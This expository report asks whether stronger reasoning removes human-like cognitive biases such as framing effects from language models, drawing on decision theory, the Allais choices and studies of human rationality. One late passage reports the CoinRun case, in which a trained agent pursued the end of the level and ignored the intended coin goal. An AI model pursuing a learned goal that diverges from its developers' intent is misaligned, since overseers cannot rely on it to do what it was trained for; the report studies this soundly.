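# Does better reasoning remove human-like biases from AI systems?

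## The question and the terms it needs

People make systematic errors of judgement, and AI systems trained on human writing make some of the same ones. Researchers have not settled whether better reasoning would remove these errors from AI systems. The standard example of such an error comes from a choice problem about a disease, first posed more than forty years ago.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent took the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths.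 They chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent took the gamble.

The two groups had the same options, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. The gamble also has the same expected value (the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability) as the certain option, since a third of 600 is 200. A person could reasonably prefer either programme. A preference that changes with the wording is harder to defend, and if the two groups were alike, at least half of these students had such a preference.

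Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. It has replicated well outside the original classrooms. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave a version of the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in an earlier replication by many laboratories. The reversal was milder than in 1981. According to the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the same survey, 66 percent took the certain option under the gain wording and 63 percent took the gamble under the loss wording.

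### Bias and the norm it departs from

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as probability theory or consistency of choice. "Systematic" means the departures run in a predictable direction, so merely misreading the question does not count. The norm has to be stated because choosing the certain programme in the disease problem is not wrong in itself. The norm there is that a preference should not reverse when only the description changes, which Rachev and colleagues call descriptive invariance. This norm belongs to decision theory. According to Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, decision theory began as a model of an idealised decision maker, not as a description of real people.

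Even when a norm has been stated, it can be unclear whether anyone has broken it. Rachev and colleagues mention accounts of the disease problem in which respondents break no rule, because the two wordings lead readers to make different assumptions about details the problem leaves out, so the two groups are answering different questions.

This report uses "bias" to mean cognitive bias, but the word has two other common meanings. In public debate, a biased AI system is usually one that shows social prejudice, treating some people worse than others because of their race, sex or another group membership. A cognitive bias may be among the causes of such prejudice, but a framing effect need not disadvantage any group. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its average estimate minus the true value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, while one whose readings scatter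 evenly around the right weight is unbiased, even if the scatter is wide enough to make its average squared error larger. Cognitive bias also has a consistent direction, but the disease problem has no true answer to compare the average choice with. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with a traveller who sees two mountain peaks change in relative height as the road turns. The traveller knows that some of those impressions are wrong, and someone could measure the peaks to find out which, but there is no such measurement for preferences.

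A human-like bias is a bias in an AI system that runs in the same direction as people's bias on the same task. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) report a clear example in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Large language models (LLMs) learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer questions by producing text piece by piece. The researchers gave six LLMs the disease problem and three similar scenarios, in both gain and loss wording, and had them answer directly. When the models were given only the scenario, all six chose the safe option less often under the loss wording. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The drop for the 1981 students was 50 points, on the disease problem alone.

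The definition of a human-like bias has to include its direction, because a model can be sensitive to wording in a way that people are not. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) is a case study of one model, Jev, which reports a probability for each option. In one scenario, the loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points on average, the same direction as would be expected in people. In an edited version, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev departed from descriptive invariance in both versions, but in the human direction only in the original.

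### Reasoning models and the two speeds of thought

The six models in the framing study answered immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's pitch that they "spend more time thinking before they respond."

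In practice this thinking is text. A language model produces its output in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model produces a stretch of tokens before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, it uses them to break the request down and consider several approaches. They are called thinking tokens or reasoning tokens (OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* uses both names), and their number is a measure of how long the model reasoned. Users may never see them in full. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a system that shows only a summary.

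*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) offers a tentative explanation for why writing out steps can improve an answer. The explanation doesn't rely on human thought. The steps lengthen the path from question to answer, and each short step may make the correct answer a little more probable than one long jump would.

Most people who expect longer thinking to weaken bias have a different explanation in mind, one from psychology. Dual-process theories hold that human thinking combines two kinds of process. In *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans describes type 1 as fast, automatic and high in capacity, and type 2 as slow, controlled and low in capacity. The two run in parallel in one family of these theories, while in the other, type 1 supplies a default answer that type 2 may then modify. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the pair as System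 1 and System 2.

A well-known puzzle illustrates the second family. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents. Most people who get it wrong can do this algebra. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises Kahneman's remedy for such errors as noticing the signs of danger, slowing down and calling on System 2.

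*A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the same picture to language models, with a bias-prone System 1 under the logical oversight of System 2. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) reports a prevalent assumption in the literature that System 1 leads to the wrong answer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes the reverse comparison and models human deliberation as a long chain of thought, the AI term for a model's written-out steps. On this view, a direct answer to the disease problem is the quick default. A few hundred thinking tokens would give the model room to restate "400 people will die" as "200 people will live", calculate both expected values and work out that both wordings describe the same outcome.

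How much of this follows from dual-process theory depends on how one defines the slow process. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a formal model of choice, assumes that System 2 decides rationally, so any bias must come from System 1. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich make a weaker claim in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, that fast processes yield default responses unless higher reasoning intervenes. They consider it a fallacy to equate fast processes with bad thinking and slow ones with correct answers. Other psychologists doubt that the features attributed to the two systems form two distinct clusters. Keren and Schul, whose criticism *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts, argued that each system's supposed features don't always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

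### Metacognition, and three meanings of "more intelligent"

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and changing course in response. Advice to slow down at the right moment is useful only to someone who can do this monitoring well enough to recognize the moment. The usual framework comes from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 divided a thinking system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which oversees it. The meta level receives information about how the task is going through monitoring and adjusts the object level through control.

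Monitoring and control can each occur without the other, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) builds a set of tests on this point. A student who senses that an answer may be wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control. Control without monitoring is like a student rechecking every answer with equal care, without knowing which ones need it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a program that connects the two for a language model. The program asks the model before an attempt how likely it is to solve the problem, asks again after each attempt how good the answer looks, and uses the replies to decide whether to stop, try a new approach or combine several attempts.

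Researchers on language models use "metacognition" more loosely than psychologists do. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition in the work they surveyed, and noted that the word often means only that a model reviews and revises its output. Much of the measurement concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is at most part of monitoring. A model that states 70 percent confidence in every answer and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

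A claim that "more intelligent" systems will be less biased can therefore mean at least three things. The system might be larger, with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), it might think for longer before it answers, or it might monitor its own thinking better and act on what it finds. These can vary separately. Chandramouli and Gernand, for instance, switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking step so that it would answer as directly as the other five models. This did not change the model's size. A model may also produce many thinking tokens without checking any of its earlier ones.

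Experiments do not always separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of writing more before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models and 360 people. Some of their comparisons paired versions of the same open model with and without training for mathematical reasoning, which held size roughly fixed. They found that size and reasoning training shifted choices in different ways. But a model with reasoning training usually also writes more before it answers, so a difference within a pair could come from the training, the extra length or both.

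### The argument for removal

The expectation that better reasoning will remove human-like biases rests on five premises. If all five hold for every such bias, a good enough reasoner will have none. If all five hold for only some biases, better reasoning would remove those and leave the rest.

1. Each human-like bias is an error by the system's own standards. It is not enough that a psychologist's norm condemns the choice. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people do accept the norm in the case of framing, since they would wish their preferences to be independent of the frame. The premise extends this to AI systems and to every human-like bias. Where a system accepts no such standard, its choice may reflect what it values and not a mistake, and on the orthogonality thesis (the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal) greater intelligence need not change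 that.

2. The bias comes from too little reasoning or from poor reasoning. This is the dual-process picture turned into a causal claim: the default answer stood because nothing good enough intervened. It implies that supplying more or better reasoning treats the cause, whatever the system originally learned the default from.

3. A better reasoner can detect the bias. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people facing a decision are normally unaware of the other ways in which someone could have framed it. A respondent who reads only that 400 people will die has nothing to compare it with. Detection means coming up with the other description unprompted, asking what one would have chosen under it, and noticing the clash. Liu and colleagues list the recognition of potential biases among the things that self-monitoring could help a model do.

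4. Having detected the bias, the reasoner will correct it. In some cases the correction is plain as soon as the problem comes into view. Tversky and Kahneman offered people a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and at the same time a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3 percent chose, gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. Of 86 people who saw the combined figures, every one chose the better pair. The disease problem has no such resolution. Someone who notices the reversal learns that the two preferences conflict, but not whether to give up the certain rescue or the gamble. The premise requires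 that the reasoner settle on one of them and then keep to it under either wording.

5. The added reasoning brings no comparable errors. Every further step in a chain of thought is another place to go wrong, and a model may use the extra length to talk itself into its first answer. The argument can tolerate small new faults. It fails if a system loses its framing effect and acquires some other distortion of about the same size, even one that no human shares.

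## How to tell an error from a different value

The argument that better reasoning removes human-like biases works only if every such bias is an error by the system's own standards. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) follows standard economics in dividing rationality into beliefs and preferences. Rational beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Rational preferences fit expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a number (a utility) to each outcome and prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Beliefs and preferences need different tests, and some unusual preferences may not be errors.

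### Three cases and their tests

An epistemic error is a belief, or a degree of confidence, that the available evidence does not support. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a medical test detects 90 percent of cases but also comes back positive for 9 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 with the disease will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 without it. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 9 percent chance of having the disease (9 out of 98). A doctor who knows these figures and is 90 percent sure that a patient with a positive result is ill has made an epistemic error, whatever the doctor wants or values. A false belief is not always an epistemic error. If a laboratory swapped two samples and nobody noticed, a doctor who trusts the report is wrong about the patient but has followed the evidence.

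A set of choices is inconsistent if no single stable ranking of outcomes can explain all of them, so the test is to look for such a ranking. For example, if someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, no ranking of the three drinks fits all of those choices.

This test depends on what counts as the same outcome. Bini and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with two questions that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first, a person has been given $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person has been given $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain sum in the first question and the gamble in the second,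 and no ranking of final sums explains both answers. A ranking that treats "losing $500" as a bad outcome in its own right might explain them, but there has to be a limit on how finely outcomes are distinguished. If "juice when tea was available" may count as a different outcome from "juice when coffee was available", then even the circle of drinks becomes consistent, and no choice could fail the test.

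A consistent but unusual value is a preference that fits a stable ranking and doesn't depend on unsupported beliefs, but differs from what most people want or what a theorist expects. The test is whether the person would keep the preference after full information and reflection. A person who leaves a well-paid career to catalogue mosses may know exactly what they are giving up. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) use this test to define a mistake as a violation of a rule of choice that the person would not maintain after understanding the full implications of the rule and of their own choices.

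### Risk aversion, impatience and harm by omission

The same behaviour can reflect a reasonable preference, a false belief or inconsistent choices. Suppose a homeowner pays $300 a year to insure a $200,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of total loss. The expected loss is $200, so the insurance costs $100 more than it returns on average. Buying it is still rational under expected utility theory if losing the house would lower the homeowner's utility by more than 1,000 times as much as paying the premium does, which is plausible for someone with little else. But if the homeowner bought the policy because they believed, against all the evidence, that one house in fifty burns down each year, the purchase rests on an epistemic error. And if the homeowner would buy the policy when it is described as "protection" but refuse it when the same terms are described as "a certain loss of $300", the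 choices are inconsistent. A scoring rule that accepts only the highest average payoff as rational would count even the well-informed homeowner's purchase as an error.

Steep discounting of the future can also be consistent. Suppose a payment loses half its value to someone with every year of delay. This person takes $100 today over $150 in a year, which is worth only $75 to them now. They would also choose $100 in ten years over $150 in eleven, and would still make that choice when the tenth year came. Psychologists more often describe people with a hyperbolic formula, in which value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose the present value of a payment is its amount divided by 1 + 0.2 × the delay in months. Then $110 in one month is worth about $92, so the person takes $100 today. But $100 in twelve months is worth about $29.40 and $110 in thirteen months about $30.60, so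 the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the twelve months have passed, they will take the $100 instead. No stable ranking of these two payments explains both the plan and the later choice.

A constant but steep rate of discounting therefore passes the consistency test. It could still rest on an epistemic error, for instance if the person greatly underestimates their chance of being alive next year. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a mere difference in time is no reason to care less about a benefit. On his view even the consistent discounter is mistaken, but that judgment rests on a claim about what people ought to care about, which doesn't follow from consistency alone.

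Whether it is a bias to judge harmful acts worse than harmful omissions also depends on a disputed theory, in this case a moral one. In a hypothetical example, a disease will kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents the disease but kills 5 in 10,000. If a parent refuses the vaccine because they think it kills more children than the disease, better information may change their decision. Another parent may accept the figures but refuse because they think causing a child's death is worse than failing to prevent one. Calling this second parent biased assumes that only the number of deaths matters, which many moral philosophers deny. But people can also apply the distinction between acts and omissions inconsistently. Someone who objects to "withdrawing treatment" but accepts "not renewing treatment", when both phrases describe the same decision, is classifying the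 harm as an act or an omission based on the wording alone.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. In one common version, a player draws one of 100 numbered balls from an urn, and the prize depends on the number.

| Gamble | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
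| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The player chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Allais was interested in players who choose A and D. To them, A, a certain $1 million, looks too good to risk, while D, a 10 percent chance of $5 million, looks better than C, an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

Let the utility of winning nothing be zero, and let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires *u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5). Choosing D over C requires the opposite, 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1), so no utilities can satisfy both conditions. Expected utility theory allows a cautious player to choose A and C and a bold one to choose B and D, so ordinary caution does not explain choosing A and D.

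Weber explains why theorists object in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*. The second pair is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options, and removing it should not affect the preference. In the table, covering the last column makes A identical to C and B identical to D. The rule that a shared part of two gambles should not affect the choice between them is called the sure-thing principle, or independence.

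The player who chooses A and D has made no epistemic error, because the player knows every probability. The choices also fit a stable ranking of the four gambles, with A above B and D above C. But no set of values for the three prizes gives A a higher probability-weighted average than B and also gives D a higher one than C. Whether the choices are inconsistent therefore depends on whether a rational person must rank gambles by that average.

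The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person does not have to. In her theory, the value of a gamble starts from the utility of its worst outcome, and each possible improvement on that outcome adds something. Expected utility theory weights an improvement by its probability *p*. Buchak weights it by *r*(*p*), where the function *r* expresses how much the person cares about improvements that may not happen. For outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, from worst to best, the value is

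*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(probability of at least *x*₂) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + *r*(probability of *x*₃) × [*u*(*x*₃) − *u*(*x*₂)].

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which shrinks small chances of improvement the most. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to this person as $1 million, so that *u*(1) = 1 and *u*(5) = 2. Gamble A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Gamble C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The person therefore chooses A and D. Under expected utility with the same utilities, B would beat A by 1.09 to 1. Buchak claims that neither beliefs nor utilities determine how to trade a worse worst case against a better best case, and that people may reasonably differ about it.

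Defenders of expected utility can object that this cautious player chooses A but would switch to B after learning more, whatever the player learned. Suppose the player learns, before choosing, whether the ball lies between 1 and 11. If it does not, A and B pay the same. If it does, B offers 10 chances in 11 of $5 million, which the player values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for A. So B is at least as good in either case, yet without this information the player takes A. To an expected utility theorist, this looks like a failure to think the problem through. Someone on Buchak's side can answer that a person who chooses in advance is choosing a whole spread of possibilities, and that A's certainty is a property of the whole spread, not of any single ball. Both sides can understand the probabilities correctly and still disagree.

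### Whether a framing effect can be rational

Framing effects look like clearer errors, because the wording changes while the options stay the same, but the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some of them. His best-known example is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez holds that these preferences can be rational, because each description draws attention to considerations that the other does not, and a hard decision may require looking at the act under both.

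An expected utility theorist can accept everything in this story except the conclusion. Agamemnon has strong reasons on both sides, and the two descriptions help him find them. But all these reasons bear on the same act, so once he has found them, he should give that act a single ranking. On this view, considering both descriptions is a stage of deliberation, and a person who still holds both rankings has not finished deliberating.

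Even if Bermúdez is right, his defence covers only some framing effects. It applies to an agent who knows that both descriptions fit the same act and still sees different reasons under each. The students who answered the disease problem in 1981 each saw only one wording. If they would have chosen the same way under both wordings after seeing them together, their original choices fail the test of reflection. A language model also fails it if it answers differently under "400 people will die" only because it never worked out how many would live.

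### Letting people revise their choices

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky applied the test of reflection to the Allais choices, and the result differed depending on whether people considered the arguments before or after first choosing. In one experiment, 29 people answered a hypothetical version, read an argument against their answers, and chose again. 17 of the 29 then chose the Allais pattern. In a second experiment, other people rated the arguments for each side before making any choice. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices then followed expected utility.

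When experimenters repeated the first design with 147 people and real payments, 41 percent of participants broke the sure-thing principle before reading an argument and 41 percent broke it afterwards. The rate held steady because switches in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, and of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to breaking it. Sixteen people switched from the Allais pattern to obeying the principle, and 31 switched the other way. For the reverse pattern (B and C in the table), which has no well-known argument in its favour, 16 people switched to obeying the principle and only 2 switched the other way. These participants seem to have treated the reverse pattern as a mistake and the Allais pattern as a defensible position.

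Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, six rules of choice as diagrams with coloured circles and asked whether each rule should determine choices for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and picked X over Y and Y over Z would automatically get X when the options were X and Z. About 85 percent accepted each rule. The participants then made 33 choices among gambles that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not (30 percent against 24 percent, a difference that chance could explain). Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

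Across all 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. These percentages varied greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same options return | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
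| Keep the same favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore which prize two gambles share (branch independence) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep a preference when both options are mixed with the same third gamble (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Prefer a gamble with better chances at every level of prize (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

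The first three rules concern whether a person has a stable ranking, and people who broke them mostly corrected themselves. This is good evidence that plain inconsistency is an error. The evidence is weaker for the Allais pattern, which breaks branch independence and therefore the broader rule of independence. There were only 22 conflicts with branch independence, and people corrected themselves in a minority of cases involving the broader rule.

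Someone who leaves a conflict uncorrected is not necessarily expressing a value. Hardly anyone would argue for taking a gamble with worse chances at every level of prize, yet participants corrected only 29 percent of their dominance violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three rules with the fewest corrections all involve mixing gambles, and they cannot say whether people disagreed with these rules or had trouble seeing how they applied. Tiredness may also have contributed.

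A correction also doesn't always show that the person endorses the rule. To measure blind rule-following, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing Z over X after picking X over Y and Y over Z. Only about 10 percent of participants accepted these opposite rules, and those who did were more likely to drop them than to change their choices to fit. But in an online experiment with 500 people that tested only independence and its opposite, participants changed their choices to fit each rule in 31 percent of conflicts.

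The online experiment also included ten questions in the style of the bat-and-ball puzzle, which measure whether people check a tempting first answer. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the rule in 30 percent. The more reflective participants were therefore about evenly split, when they should have favored the rule more strongly if breaking independence were simply a failure to reflect.

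*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) argues that expected utility may be the wrong standard for judging people who regard their violations of its axioms as rational and keep them on purpose. Current evidence suggests this is plausible for independence but unlikely for transitivity. A bias that violates independence might therefore be an error in one person and a considered attitude to risk in another, even if both made the same choices.

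### Whether behaviour alone can settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation would separate the two people. They describe an agent by two components. A reward function *R* represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who sees only the behaviour, but knows it perfectly in every situation, can recover *R* and *p*.

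Different combinations of reward and planner could explain why an agent always picks A over B. The agent may get a reward of 1 from A and 0 from B, and have a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. It may instead get −1 from A and 0 from B, and have a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward, so it always chooses the option it values less. Or it may get 0 from both and have a planner that outputs A whatever the reward.

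Adding more options does not help, because every further observation fits both explanations equally well. For any planner *p*, define an anti-planner −*p* that does with a reward function whatever *p* would do with its negative. Applying −*p* to −*R* then gives the same behaviour as applying *p* to *R*, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, if the agent also picks B over C, then under the reversed explanation it hates A most, B less and C least.

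Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, does not settle whether an agent is normal or backward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. A program for the normal pair becomes a program for the reversed pair with two short additions, one to negate the reward and one to negate the planner, so the two programs are nearly the same length.

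The problem is worse for humans, because Occam's razor would favour useless explanations of their behaviour over sensible ones. Any planner and reward function that produce a person's behaviour must contain enough information to specify it, so their program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Some useless explanations come close to this minimum. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, so the person never makes a mistake. Another reverses both parts, so the same person is wrong at every step. A sensible explanation needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts this person's bids and why it shifts them more for chocolate than for wine.

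Some parts of this argument are more certain than others. The cancellation of the minus signs is proven. The claims about simplicity hold only for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the useless ones. They support this with examples and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

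Asking people to reflect does not solve the problem, because a revised choice is also behaviour. Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly assume that revised choices reveal what people want better than the original ones do. This assumption is reasonable, since participants have more information the second time, but no amount of data on choices could establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

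### Adding assumptions about typical errors

Yet people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already shown how a computer could use such assumptions. They gave a program a short list of ways planning can go wrong, including short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, and had it infer an agent's errors and preferences together.

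Suppose a woman repeatedly sets out for a vegetarian café but buys a doughnut at a shop she passes. A program that treats all departures from her best option as random noise will infer that she likes doughnuts more than salad, because random mistakes would not keep leading her to doughnuts. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting can also consider that she prefers salad while the doughnut is some distance away but gives in when it is close. If she sometimes takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Even this second program compares only the explanations it was given, which do not include a backward planner.

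A list of known errors makes it possible in practice to infer what someone wants, but the list has to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone is still not enough. A program with the wrong list can be confident but badly wrong about what someone wants. This risk is probably greater when interpreting AI systems than people, because psychologists compiled the known errors by studying people, and an AI system may have faults that no person shares. However, researchers know things about an AI system that the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not, including what its developers trained it to do.

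However, knowing how a system was trained does not always reveal its goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which during training was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

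In training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had called for the same behaviour. Unlike the planner and the anti-planner, these two goals led to different behaviour once the researchers changed the levels. A different goal is the more natural reading of the result, because the agent ran past coins in plain view and its behaviour fits a consistent preference for the end of the level. It could still be argued that the agent was pursuing the coin and had a fixed false belief about where to find it. The agent failed by the researchers' standard, but it made no error in pursuing the goal that it seems to have learned. Better reasoning would therefore have had nothing to correct, and a more skilful version would have reached the end of the level sooner.

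## What intelligence does to bias in people

Psychologists can test part of the argument for removal on people by comparing their intelligence scores with their results on tests of bias. If better reasoners detect and correct their biases, as premises 3 and 4 require, people with higher scores should be less biased. This is true for some biases, but for others, including the framing effect when each person sees only one wording, researchers have found little or no difference among university students.

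### What it takes to override a bias

Keith Stanovich explains this pattern by arguing that a person who gives up a tempting wrong answer must have learned the relevant rule, notice that the answer conflicts with it, and hold the answer back while working out a better one. He discusses this account in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a Beautiful Minds interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman.

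A person can fail at any of these points. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, give another version of the earlier problem about a positive medical test. People most often put the chance of infection at 95 percent, but it is about 2 percent. Someone who never learned to combine a test result with the base rate (how common the infection is) has no reason to doubt the 95 percent answer.

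The bat-and-ball puzzle is different, because people usually know the algebra they need but don't notice that they need it. Shane Frederick, who included the puzzle in a short test of cognitive reflection, found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer.

In some logic problems, experimenters tell people to ignore what they know about the world, so people don't have to notice for themselves that they should. For example, experimenters ask people to accept that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes, and then ask whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. It does follow, and the hard part is checking the logic without being influenced by what they know about cigarettes.

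Stanovich calls this last skill cognitive decoupling, the ability to reason about a supposition without confusing it with reality. He conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, mainly measure this skill. They reveal much less about noticing, because test-takers get exact instructions and often face no tempting wrong answer. On this account, intelligence helps mainly with the override, and only after the person has the rule and sees that it applies. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that Frederick's test predicted performance on other bias problems even after accounting for intelligence. This fits the idea that noticing is partly a separate trait.

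Intelligent people may also have fewer biased intuitions to override. Thompson and colleagues (2018) gave people problems in which statistics pointed to one answer and a stereotype to another. The statistics interfered when high-capacity reasoners tried to judge by the stereotype, whereas the stereotype interfered when low-capacity reasoners tried to judge by the statistics. The probabilities seem to have come to mind automatically for the high-capacity group. Stanovich accepts that people can practise a rule until they apply it automatically. A lower rate of bias in one group is therefore weak evidence that its members deliberated more.

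### Which biases track intelligence

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in which many biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included framing effects, anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate), neglect of base rates, the preference for harm by omission over harm by action, and the certainty effect (the extra weight people give to sure outcomes) behind the Allais choices.

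In another experiment, people of higher ability did avoid some other biases. One was denominator neglect, as when someone prefers 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is more than 1. Another was probability matching, as when someone knows that 70 percent of the cards in a deck are red and the rest are black, and so guesses red for a random 70 percent of the cards and black for the others. That person will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 percent for someone who always guesses red.

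Stanovich and his colleagues later built a test battery that covers 20 components of rational thinking. He gave Beautiful Minds these approximate correlations with cognitive ability, along with his view of myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side:

| Component | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, numeracy, judging logic apart from belief | .45 to .55 |
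| Avoiding framing effects, anchoring and overconfidence; evaluating informal arguments | .25 to .35 |
| Avoiding anomalies of preference; discounting of future rewards | fairly low |
| Avoiding myside bias | none |

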